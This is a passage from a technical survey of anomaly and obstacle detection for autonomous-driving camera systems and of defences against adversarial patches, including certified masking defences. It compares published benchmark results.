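This method performed poorly when it used features from ordinary segmentation networks, with an AP of 22.5 on the anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan and 25.9 on its obstacles.

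Better features have since made the idea competitive. PixOOD takes its features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabeled photographs, and keeps that network's weights fixed. It cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. For each class, it combines the logit from a small trained classifier with the distance to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes, and converts the pair into a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the patch resembles the class. The anomaly score is one minus the highest of these numbers, so a patch scores high only if it resembles none of the classes. PixOOD needs training, but only on ordinary images. De Martino and colleagues adapted it from streets to railways by retraining it on ordinary railway scenes, without collecting images of obstacles.

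Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, measured the effect of the features directly. They estimated how densely the training data surrounds each location, first using features from a network trained to label photographs, then using features from a network of the same design trained without labels. Averaged over three validation sets, the AP was 51.9 with the first network and 68.7 with the second. A team getting poor results from a distance score should therefore probably change the features before refining the formula.

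### Training with stand-in unknowns

Outlier exposure trains the network to react to unfamiliar objects. Developers cut objects out of a general photo collection such as COCO, paste them into street scenes and train the network to give them high anomaly scores. A method called Meta-OoD does this by rewarding high entropy H on the pasted pixels:

L = L(known pixels) − λ × average of H(p) over pasted pixels

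Here L is the loss and λ sets the weight given to the pasted pixels. With three labels, the entropy is highest when each gets a third of the probability. The pasted pixels give the model examples that fit none of its classes, which ordinary training lacks.

Other methods use the pasted objects differently. PEBAL lets the network abstain and trains it to give pasted pixels high energy. RPL+CoroCL trains an additional module and leaves the segmentation network unchanged, which should suit a team that has already approved its network and does not want to retest it on ordinary cars and pedestrians.

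The network may learn to recognise the stand-ins instead of unfamiliarity in general, because pasted objects often have sharp edges and lighting that does not match the scene. No photo collection covers every object that could fall off a lorry, and Delić and colleagues point out that the quality and coverage of the stand-ins limit how well these methods can work. Developers also have to exclude the pasted categories from the test set, since a dog is no longer an unknown object for a network trained on pasted dogs.

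### Rejecting regions that no class claims

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mask2Anomaly* that the usual pixel-by-pixel approach causes high uncertainty at object borders and many false alarms. A mask-based network such as Mask2Former instead starts by proposing regions, typically 100. Each proposal, called a query, consists of class probabilities and a mask, which gives each pixel's probability of belonging to the region. This reduces uncertainty at the border between a car and the road, because a pixel there usually belongs to one mask or the other.

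RbA, short for "rejected by all", flags the pixels that no known class claims. Maskomaly applies a similar idea to a trained network without changing it. It starts with a score of 1 everywhere and goes through the queries that have a known class and a class confidence above a threshold such as 0.7. For each of these, it lowers a pixel's score to

1 − (mask probability × class confidence)

if that is less than the current score. Suppose a query labels a region "car" with a confidence of 0.98. A pixel inside it with a mask probability of 0.95 ends up with a score of 0.07. If the best mask over a pallet has a mask probability of 0.3 and a class confidence of 0.8, the score stays at 0.76.

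Maskomaly then adds positive evidence from four of the network's 100 queries, numbers 31, 32, 49 and 83, which tended to respond to anomalies. It mixes their output into the final map with a weight of 0.4. This needs no retraining, but the query numbers apply only to one trained copy of the network. A team that trains its own copy will need pictures of anomalies to find the corresponding queries.

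### Checking candidates with CLIP

Yan and Elger extended Maskomaly with a four-step check for objects on the road. The check uses CLIP, which can measure how well a picture matches a phrase.

1. Maskomaly produces its anomaly map as above.
2. Query number 20, which consistently covers the road, gives a road mask. The software traces the outline of this mask and fills it in, then marks every gap, meaning any area inside the outline that the road mask leaves out. A gap may be a car, a pedestrian or a pallet.
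3. The software crops each gap out of the photograph, and CLIP compares the crop with 19 phrases for the Cityscapes classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If the confidence for one of them exceeds 0.8, the software treats the object as known.
4. If none does, the software sets the anomaly score of the gap to 0.99. Everywhere else the original map stays in place.

CLIP's confidences also come from a softmax, so with only these 19 phrases the check reintroduces a closed list of labels. A pallet could get 0.85 for "wall" because the other phrases fit even worse. In a second version, Yan and Elger added vague phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road", which can score highest when none of the 19 fits well. This raised the AP on the Lost and Found images from 67.4 to 75.0.

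The table gives a selection of their results. All columns show AP except the one for FPR95, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Method | What it needs | Lost and Found | Lost and Found, FPR95 | Static (pasted objects) | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Existing network | 6.0 | 45.6% | 14.2 | 43.4 |
| SML | Existing network | 36.6 | 14.5% | 48.7 | 18.6 |
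| Maskomaly | Existing mask network | 17.2 | 35.7% | 53.1 | 88.5 |
| RbA | Retraining | 61.0 | 10.6% | 59.1 | – |
| RbA with outlier exposure | Retraining, pasted objects | 70.8 | 6.3% | 75.5 | – |
| PEBAL | Retraining, pasted objects | 58.8 | 4.8% | 92.1 | 10.5 |
| RPL+CoroCL | Extra module, pasted objects | 70.6 | 2.5% | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Road outline and CLIP | Existing mask network, CLIP | 75.0 | 11.2% | 65.4 | 93.2 |

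The new method has the highest AP on Lost and Found, but its FPR95 is more than four times that of RPL+CoroCL. On a full-size image, that would mean about 235,000 wrongly flagged pixels instead of 53,000. The vague phrases did not change the FPR95. FPR95 depends on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to catch, and CLIP cannot help with an object that leaves no gap in the road mask. If the network labels a pallet as road, the mask covers it and the software never sends it to CLIP. An object at the edge of the road may also fall outside the outline. The method therefore helps most with obstacles that the network has not labelled as road.

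Delić and colleagues measured a higher AP on these images, 81.8, for UNO, a mask-based method from 2024 that is missing from the comparison.

### Why rankings do not carry over

PEBAL scores 92.1 on the pasted objects in Static but 10.5 on the small real obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, so a good score on pasted images is weak evidence of performance on real ones. PEBAL trained on pasted objects, so the Static images resemble its training data more than a real road does. RPL+CoroCL and Meta-OoD also trained on pasted objects but reached 96.9 and 94.1 on the same obstacles, so outlier exposure alone does not explain PEBAL's low score.

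The ranking of methods that need no training also changes between datasets. SML does much better than plain softmax confidence on Lost and Found but much worse on the obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, where it flags 91% of normal pixels at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous ones. Maskomaly goes from 17.2 to 88.5 between the same two columns. On RoadAnomaly, the combination of road outline and CLIP has an AP of 75.6 and an FPR95 of 28.9%. RbA does better on both measures, with outlier exposure (85.4 and 6.9%) and without it (78.5 and 11.8%).

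Scores for the same method can also differ between papers. He et al. report an AP of 44.2 for PEBAL on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with 58.8 in the table above. They also find that SML outperforms softmax confidence on the anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan, while Yan and Elger find the opposite. Different image splits and underlying networks probably account for much of this. Comparing methods only within one table is safer, and testing the two or three best candidates on one's own recordings is safer still.

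Recordings can also mislead if the normal and anomalous images come from different cameras. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones and got an almost perfect result. But the clean roads all came from Cityscapes and the damaged ones from another dataset, so the researchers concluded that the detector had mainly learned to tell the two datasets apart. A team that films its test obstacles with a new camera could make the same mistake.

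### Detection in fog

Most benchmark images show clear weather. Schmidt and colleagues added simulated fog to the Lost and Found images and tested two detectors, neither of which had trained on stand-in unknowns. False alarms rose sharply for U3HS, which uses a convolutional network, but not for Prior2Former, which uses a mask-based transformer. The table gives the results for all three fog densities, with the group's detector of foggy images in the last row.

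| Measure | No fog | Light | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS, AP | 55.8 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| U3HS, FPR95 | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Prior2Former, AP | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Prior2Former, FPR95 | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Fog detector, FPR95 | – | 92.3% | 84.6% | 47.8% |

Most of U3HS's drop in performance occurred in the lightest fog, which the fog detector could hardly distinguish from clear weather. A car that relied on such a detector to warn it when obstacle detection was unreliable would get no useful warning, even though false alarms had nearly doubled. Fog did little harm to Prior2Former, whose AP rose slightly, perhaps because fog hides distant clutter that would otherwise cause false alarms. The two detectors differ in too many ways to attribute this robustness to Prior2Former's mask-based design alone. Simulated fog also leaves out wet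 lenses and headlight glare, so a team that operates in fog still needs real foggy images.

### Vision-language features and observers

CLIP can also take part in training. He and colleagues wanted to reduce false alarms on sky and vegetation, which are familiar classes but vary so much in colour and texture that detectors often flag them. Their VL-Anomaly starts from Mask2Anomaly, the detector by Rai and colleagues, and trains an added module to bring the features of each pixel and each mask close to CLIP's representation of the correct class name. The words around the class name are not real words but lists of numbers that training adjusts. When the detector runs, it combines three measures of how well class k fits a pixel:

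S = 1 − max over k of (0.7 × network confidence + 0.2 × similarity of the pixel to the class text + 0.1 × similarity of the whole image to the class text)

On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the AP rose from 46.0 for Mask2Anomaly to 69.5, but the FPR95 also rose, from 4.4% to 8.4%. So the map became cleaner overall, but the hardest obstacles became harder to separate from the background. Most of the gain came from the pixel-level text features. Adding the whole-image term lowered the AP by 0.2 points and the FPR95 from 9.2% to 8.4%, and slowed the detector from 7.9 to 6.7 frames per second. He and colleagues set the three weights by hand after looking at several datasets, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

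A full vision-language model can assess what pixel scores cannot capture, such as whether traffic lights carried on the back of a lorry apply to the car. Runwal and colleagues tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an Nvidia model with about seven billion weights, as an observer that runs alongside the driving software once or twice a second. It takes five frames covering five seconds and outputs "Normal" or "Anomaly", which would trigger a handover to a fallback system if it were "Anomaly". The unoptimised model took about 25 seconds per frame. A faster implementation took just under half a second on a high-end desktop graphics card.

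The observer flagged 51 of 66 hazardous cases (77% recall) on clips from practice material for the British hazard perception test. It also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases, so only 38% of its alarms were correct. The researchers' safety goals are at least 90% recall and at least 80% precision. They count the precision goal as met based on a test with still pictures of road damage, but recall in that test was only 47%. No version met both goals. The researchers write that the observer must not be the only safety layer until its recall improves.

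On still images, the version of the model with weights compressed to a four-bit format called NF4 gave the best results of those tested, but on video its recall fell to 10.6%. Accuracy didn't reflect this drop and instead rose from 60% to 69%, because the compressed model answered "Normal" most of the time and most cases were normal. Always answering "Normal" would have given 73%. Any change to a detector's size or number format therefore calls for a new test of recall on the type of input that the vehicle will use.

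An observer of this kind produces one output for the whole scene without locating the hazard. That output can make a car drive more cautiously, but the planner can't use it to decide which way to steer. The observer is therefore better used alongside a pixel-level detector than in place of one.

### The current leaders

In a comparison from September 2026, Delić and colleagues list their own method, SAFe, as the best on the obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, with an AP of 95.5 and an FPR95 of 0.04%. RbA has 95.1 and 0.1%. On the larger anomalies, UNO leads with an AP of 96.3 and an FPR95 of 2.0%, and SAFe has 95.9 and 4.1%. These gaps are so small that the order of the top methods has little practical meaning. On Lost and Found, de Martino and colleagues report that PixOOD ranked first in July 2026.

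SAFe works in two stages. It takes features from two versions of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and estimates for each class y how probable the features z at a location are. Weighting the classes by how common they are gives

p(z) = Σ over y of p(z | y) × P(y),

and a low p(z) means an unfamiliar location. SAM3, a model that can outline any object in an image, then divides the picture into segments, and SAFe averages the score within each one. Finally, SAM3 finds everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and SAFe sets the score there to the minimum. In one example this removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road surface.

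The final step could also remove a real obstacle from the map, such as a flat piece of cardboard that SAM3 classifies as road. On the Lost and Found validation images, the two refinements together raised SAFe's AP from 60.4 to 81.3 but also raised its FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. Both increases would be expected if the refinements clean up most of the image but erase parts of a few real obstacles.

Detectors score far below 96 on harder tests, so the problem may be further from solved than that figure suggests. OoDIS, a benchmark that uses images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes, asks a detector to outline each unknown object separately. SAFe leads with an AP of 41.7 on the road obstacles, 32.6 on Lost and Found and 17.7 on the larger anomalies. Part of the drop comes from the stricter task, because a detector that finds two boxes on the road but outlines them as one loses points even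 though a car would brake correctly.

ISSU, a larger benchmark with its own training images, shows the effect of changing the surroundings. For anomalies in still images, RbA's FPR95 was 3.9% when it was trained on ISSU and 80.7% when it was trained on Cityscapes. SAFe's FPR95 hardly changed, at 17.7% with ISSU training and 16.9% with Cityscapes, but its AP fell from 58.8 to 32.1. For small obstacles on the road in the same images, SAFe's AP fell only from 95.8 to 93.8. A company's existing thresholds will probably fail when it expands to a new country, though features from a broadly trained network seem to reduce the loss of performance.

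### Choosing a detector

If the team can change the segmentation network, RbA with outlier exposure is a reasonable starting point, provided the team checks afterwards that accuracy on ordinary classes has not dropped. If the network has to stay as it is but its logits are accessible, SML or the energy score takes almost no effort to try, and a mask-based network also allows Maskomaly or the CLIP check. If a purchased perception unit outputs only finished labels, none of these scores is available, and the team needs a separate detector that works from the camera image, such as PixOOD.

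Several strong methods are too slow to use while driving. The table shows how far a car moving at 50 km/h travels during each method's published processing time. These times were measured on different computers, so the distances are only a rough guide.

| Detector | Hardware | Time per result | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, accelerated, images 640 pixels wide | Embedded Nvidia computer | 0.013 s | 0.2 m |
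| VL-Anomaly | Desktop graphics card | 0.15 s | 2 m |
| Cosmos observer | Desktop graphics card | 0.49 s | 7 m |
| SAFe | Workstation graphics card | 7.7 s | 107 m |

De Martino and colleagues aim for 25 frames per second. The original PixOOD software ran at about four on their embedded computer, mainly because one stage ran on the ordinary processor instead of the graphics chip. Moving that stage and compiling the whole program for the hardware raised the speed to 75. SAFe is much too slow to use while driving, but it could search a fleet's recordings overnight for objects worth adding to the training data.

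Detectors often gain speed by shrinking the image, which makes small objects harder to find, so the next step is to decide the smallest object that matters. With a camera that spreads 2,000 pixels over 50 degrees, a patch of 14 by 14 pixels covers about 18 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres. If the software first shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the same patch covers about 57 centimetres, so a brick fills only a small part of it. On a set of railway images with artificial obstacles, a version of PixOOD with 16-pixel patches had an AP of 56.8 when the images were 1,792 pixels wide and 10.6 at 640. The AP of the version with 14-pixel patches fell only from 43.6 to 39.5. PixOOD's AP of 87.5 on Lost and Found comes from full-size images, while its speed of 75 frames per second comes from small ones, so a buyer should ask for both figures at the same image size. Recall should also be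 measured separately for each object size and distance, because a detector can have a good overall AP and still miss every brick.

Once a detector runs on local recordings, the position of its false alarms helps to identify their cause. False alarms that form thin outlines around cars and people usually mean that the anomaly score also rises where the network is unsure which of two known classes it sees. Replacing softmax confidence with the energy score, smoothing the borders or moving to a mask-based network should help. Discarding every thin region is quicker but would also remove chains and poles.

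False alarms on shadows, lane markings and patches of fresh tarmac suggest that the detector reacts to brightness and texture. Runwal and colleagues' road damage detector raised false alarms on lane markings. Driving the same street in the morning and the afternoon is a simple way to tell shadows from potholes, because the shadows will have moved. More training images with hard shadows may fix the problem, and a stereo camera can confirm that the surface is flat.

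Alarms also cluster near the horizon because distant objects, such as a sign, a bridge or a car 150 metres away, cover so few pixels that they may resemble nothing in the training set. Ignoring the top of the image would remove these alarms, but the cut-off has to depend on speed. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage, so the detector must be reliable well beyond that distance.

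## Detecting and neutralising adversarial patches

A detector for unknown objects might also catch adversarial patches, because a printed pattern on a pedestrian's shirt looks unlike anything in the usual training images. But it may miss a patch that makes the network highly confident in a familiar label, because that confidence lowers any anomaly score that depends on logits. Two studies of street scenes provide indirect evidence, although neither tested a printed patch.

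### Repainting the scene from its labels

If a segmentation network labels a pallet as road, a picture painted from its labels will show empty road where the camera saw a pallet. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, built a detector on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel of the photograph.
2. An image generator, trained on Cityscapes, paints a street scene from the labels alone.
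3. A "discrepancy network" compares the photograph, the painting and the labels, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

The third step needs a trained network because the painting never matches the photograph exactly. A red car may come out blue, for instance, and simply subtracting one image from the other would flag it. To train the network, the group took correct label maps, gave some of the objects random wrong labels, repainted the scenes and taught the network to find the altered objects. The method therefore needs no training examples that stand in for unknown objects.

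The method beat older ones based on uncertainty or on reconstructing road texture, on both the Lost and Found dataset and RoadAnomaly, which the group collected for this test. It missed some animals that the segmentation network had labelled as people, though a planner would still have had an obstacle marked there. It also raised false alarms on an unusual fence and a dark sky.

To detect attacks, the group kept the repainting but replaced the discrepancy network with a simpler comparison. They summarised the edge directions in the photograph and in its repainted version, measured the distance between the two summaries, and trained a small classifier to detect attacks from that distance. Given a random attacked image and a random clean one, the detector ranked them correctly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack, the network and the dataset. An earlier method that compares overlapping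 crops did about as well but needed 50 pairs of crops per image.

All these attacks were digital and changed pixels across the whole image. They made nearly the entire label map wrong, for example by giving every pixel the same label, so the painting looked nothing like the photograph. A patch that hides one pedestrian would leave most of the map correct, so the distance for the whole image would probably change very little. The discrepancy network checks each location separately and seems better suited to patches, but the group did not test it on attacks. It could not catch stickers that cause a stop sign to be misclassified as a speed limit sign, because Cityscapes has a single class for all traffic signs and the label map would stay the same.

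### Measuring uncertainty over the whole image

In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) examined whether an attack changes how uncertain a segmentation network is. They averaged three measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the class probabilities, over all the pixels of an image. They also computed the average probability of each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, giving 22 numbers per image.

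Maag and Fischer tried four detectors on these numbers. One was a threshold on average entropy, and two others were trained only on clean images. The fourth, a logistic regression, was trained on clean images and one type of weak attack, then tested on other types of attack. It was usually the best, with an accuracy of up to 100%. Against an attack that erased only the pedestrians, it reached 97% on one network. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the accuracy at whichever threshold worked best.

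Most of the attacks again altered the whole image, but one was a patch applied digitally to Cityscapes photographs. The patch caused 36 percentage points more wrong pixels on one of the two tested networks than on the other, and the detector worked better on the network with more errors. So a patch that causes errors across the whole scene is easier to detect than one that does limited damage, which is all an attacker needs to hide a single pedestrian.

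The study also found that an attack can make a network less uncertain. After one repeated attack, the network confidently divided the picture into a few large regions, with lower average entropy than for a clean image. An unknown-object detector that flags only high uncertainty would rate such a picture as more normal than a clean one. On this evidence, a team should plan a separate defence against patches, even if its unknown-object detector catches some of them.

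### Looking for unusual influence

A patch has to outweigh everything else in view despite being small, so several defences search for small areas with that much influence. In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) studied patches that hide people from the detector YOLO. They used Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of an image raise the probability of a chosen class. Surprisingly, the patch usually raised the probability of "person" more than the person did. They suggest that the patch creates phantom people that confuse the detector, but they could not prove this.

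Their first defence colours the most influential 15% of pixels grey and runs YOLO again. YOLO had missed the person in all 50 patched test images, but with the defence it missed the person in only four, and it still found the person in all 50 clean images. The filtering took about 85 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.2 metres. In the group's example, the patch kept working when less than 10% of the pixels were grey, and the grey covered too much of the person when the share was above 30%.

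Their second defence, which does not rely on influence, starts from the block of the image most likely to contain a person and enlarges the visible region step by step, running the detector each time. A person detected in a small region should normally remain detectable in a larger one, so the software raises an alarm if the person disappears as the region grows. This caught 95 of 100 attacks with no false alarms on 100 clean images. It also caught all 20 photographs of people wearing real T-shirts with adversarial prints. The group had not used these photographs to develop the method. Each image took about 1.5 seconds to check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres, so the method suits spot checks better than emergency braking.

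*Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents TaintRadar, which covers the part of the image that most influences the classifier and checks how far the original label falls in its ranking. A label produced by a patch drops much further than a correct one because the evidence for it is all in one place. The evidence for a real cat is spread over its ears, body and tail, so "cat" stays near the top when one part is covered. TaintRadar caught over 93% of attacks on a scene classifier with 6% false alarms, and took about 80 milliseconds. Results with printed objects were similar, but it caught only about 73% of attacks that used glasses designed to fool face recognition.

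A false-alarm rate of 6% would be far too high for a car that acted on every alarm, because at 25 frames per second it would produce 90 false alarms a minute on an empty road.

### Looking for unusual texture or activation

Other defences look for traces of a patch in the image or the network. Jedi searches for small windows with unusually disordered pixel values, because patches tend to be busier than their surroundings. It then estimates the patch's full outline and covers the patch. Themis looks for dense groups of strong activations in the network's first layer, covers each group, and checks whether the output changes. NAPGuard trains a YOLO detector on a single class, "patch".

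Most methods of this kind need a threshold for what counts as disordered or strong. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, point out that the best threshold depends on the dataset, the network and the attack, and that an attacker can design a patch to stay just below it. Their detector, SpaNN, uses many thresholds at once:

1. It takes the output of an early layer of the protected network and adds up the channels, which gives one map of activation strength.
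2. It applies 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the map's highest value. At each one, it marks every location that reaches the threshold.
3. It groups neighbouring marked locations into clusters, ignoring any group of fewer than four.
4. For each threshold it records four numbers: how many locations it marked, how many clusters they form, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster.
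5. A small network receives the resulting 80 numbers as four curves and outputs an attack score between 0 and 1.

The curves for patched images differ in shape from those for clean images, whether there is one patch or several, so the detector can learn from single patches and still recognise several together. The table gives the accuracy of four detectors, counting both attacks caught and clean images accepted. It includes only attacks that succeeded against the unprotected network. Guessing would give about 50%.

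| Task and number of patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people, one | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| Detecting people, two | 95.1% | 92.6% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Classifying photographs, one | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| Classifying photographs, two | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% |
| Classifying photographs, four | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% |

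Themis is slightly better than SpaNN for a single patch on a classifier but close to chance with four, because its design assumes that an image contains at most one. With two patches, the second may still determine the output after the first is covered. SpaNN does not use the model's output, so it also detects attacks that fail. When a single patch failed to hide a person, SpaNN's accuracy was 92% and Jedi's was 51%. Detecting failed attacks is useful to a fleet operator because they may mean that someone is testing patterns on its cars.

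The tests used only digitally inserted patches, and the models attacked, YOLOv2 and ResNet-50, are both old. SpaNN only raises an alarm. It does not locate the patch or recover the missed pedestrian detection, so the vehicle still needs another source of information about what is ahead.

### Attackers who know the defence

All the results for SpaNN in the table come from attackers who ignored the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can instead add it to the optimisation, which is called an adaptive attack. Byrd Victorica and colleagues combined the two aims in one quantity to minimise,

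(1 − γ) × attack loss + γ × average detection score,

where a low attack loss means that the patch hides people well, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm.

As γ rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches lost their effect on the unprotected detector even faster. An attacker therefore had to sacrifice much of the attack's effect to evade SpaNN. The other defences did worse. Patches optimised only against SpaNN also evaded Jedi and Themis, whose detection rates fell well below those their developers had reported for adaptive attacks. NAPGuard performed well until γ reached 0.95, when its performance dropped sharply.

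Liang and colleagues attacked their own first defence by adjusting each patch to cut its Grad-CAM influence by about 70%, while trying to keep its ability to hide people. After this, 28 of the 50 patches escaped the defence, up from four. The slower region-growing method still caught 47 of the 50 adjusted patches, but the group had designed them to evade Grad-CAM, not region growing. An attacker could also optimise a patch to keep the person hidden in small regions, and the group did not measure how well that would work.

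Keeping a defence secret is a weak substitute for such a test. Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker knows the segmentation network but not the detector, but such secrets can get out, as happened when a model was extracted from a camera for the Flock tests. Lis's group expected their edge comparison to be hard to attack because it has no simple gradient, but an attacker can often replace such a step with a smooth approximation or search by trial and error. A defence may therefore survive one adaptive attack only because that attack was weak.

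*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) states that adaptive attacks routinely break defences supported only by test results. This is the main argument for a certified defence, which comes with a proof that holds for every attack within stated limits.

### Double masking and its proof

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents the best-known certified defence for classifiers. It assumes one square patch, up to a chosen size, anywhere in the image. The attacker may know everything about the defence and may set the pixels inside the patch to any values, so the proof covers a printed patch in sunshine, shade or coloured light.

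The defence covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. The masks have to be placed so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. Saxena and colleagues use images 32 pixels wide, patches of 5 pixels and a spacing of 5, so their masks are 9 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 8. A patch that starts at pixel 4 ends at pixel 8 and is just covered, while one that starts at pixel 5 falls under the next mask. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks.

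In the first round, the classifier labels the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all 36 labels agree, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise, it begins a second round, in which it keeps each mask that gave a minority label in place and adds every other mask in turn. If the minority label stays the same under all the second masks, the defence outputs it. If none passes this test, the defence outputs the majority label, meaning the most common one from the first round.

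The proof requires one condition. For the image x without a patch, with correct label y, the classifier F has to be right under every pair of masks:

F(x with masks i and j) = y for all i and j, including i = j.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch. Some mask, say number 14, covers it completely. With mask 14 in place, the patched image is identical to the clean image with mask 14, so the classifier gives the correct label. This rules out a wrong output at each of the three possible exits:

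- If all 36 labels agree, they agree with the label under mask 14, which is correct.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round. Adding mask 14 removes the patch, which brings back the correct label and breaks the agreement.
- If the majority label is wrong, the correct label under mask 14 is in the minority. It passes the second round, because every second mask falls on an image that no longer contains the patch. The defence therefore outputs it before it can fall back on the majority.

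A clean image usually needs only the first 36 runs. Checking the condition takes 666 runs, 36 with one mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two. If each run took 5 milliseconds and they were done one after another, the first round would take 0.18 seconds and the full check 3.3 seconds. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h would travel 2.5 metres during the first round and 46 metres during the full check. Processing many masked images together would shorten both times.

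On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images for which it provably makes no error under any patch covering 2% of the pixels, was 62.1%. The other images may or may not be vulnerable. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean images because they relied on networks in which each feature depends on a small part of the image.

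### Why traffic signs are hard to certify

Masking works on a photograph of a dog because the dog is still recognisable with two pieces missing, but on a speed-limit sign a single mask can hide the digits. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, assuming a patch that covers 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the test images. Masks near the border raised one classifier's error to about 3%, while the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. With that classifier, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

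The remedy was to train the classifier on images covered by pairs of the same masks, with central positions chosen more often. This left the defence and its proof unchanged and raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean signs was 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained ResNet-50 without it.

The group also attacked the signs with digital patches. PatchCleanser with normal training slightly reduced accuracy under attack, from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the classifier made so many errors on masked signs. With the new training, accuracy under attack was 85.7%. The attack was optimised against the undefended classifier, so an attack designed to beat the defence might lower accuracy further, though it could not go below the certified 60.0% on the same images.

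The assumed patch, 2% of the pixels, would be only about 9 centimetres wide on a 60-centimetre sign that fills the image. Eykholt's group used several stickers on one stop sign, which a guarantee for a single patch does not cover. In a full camera image, rather than a crop of the sign, a patch also grows as the car approaches. Halving the distance roughly quadruples its area, so a certificate for 2% of the pixels may hold at 40 metres and fail at 20.

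### Certificates for images that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image whose correct label is known. This is useful for evaluating a system before release, but a car on the road doesn't have the correct label and can't assume the image is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the software can't solve this by treating the network's own answer as the label and issuing a certificate when every pair of masks gives that answer. If a patch has changed the answer on an image that was certifiable, the mask that covers the patch will restore the original label. That label differs from the network's answer, so the software can never certify the patched image.

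MRCert solves this by using up to four masks. Roughly, it looks for a first mask after which no combination of three more changes the label. If one exists, it has probably removed a patch, and the extra masks rule out deception by a second patch. The certificate then guarantees that the label is the one the defence would have given without the patch. That label can still be wrong if the network would have misclassified the clean image.

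The table compares MRCert with two recent defences on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and CrossCert's VOT belongs to a different family of defences, which combine predictions from small parts of the image. The last column gives the share of images that remain certifiable after any patch of the assumed size.

| Defence | Patch width | Accuracy on clean images | Certified | Certified even when patched |
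|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert can guarantee a certificate for fewer than one in six images that contain a patch 32 pixels wide, even though the patch covers only 2% of the image. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. PatchCURE and VOT could not certify any images against two larger patches, each 48 pixels wide. *CertMask* (2025), another successor to PatchCleanser, arranges the masks more efficiently but still assumes a square patch covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image.

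Certification is less developed for detectors, which cars need more than classifiers. ObjectSeeker, as Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe it, divides the image with 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines. For each line, it blanks out one side and then the other, and it runs the detector on the resulting 120 images. If a patch hides a pedestrian in the full image, the detector may find the pedestrian when the patch is blanked out, and ObjectSeeker then adds the missing box to the output. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, so a patch could still make a car brake for an object that isn't there. ObjectSeeker also assumes there is one patch, and the version for two requires much more computation and some knowledge of the patches.

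### Defences on a production driving system

Most of these studies measure errors in labels or bounding boxes, but a driver-assistance system also has to estimate distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several defences on the main network of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system with public code. They altered the part of each video frame that showed the car ahead and measured the error in the predicted distance. They also tested stop-sign detection with YOLOv8. All the attacks were digital.

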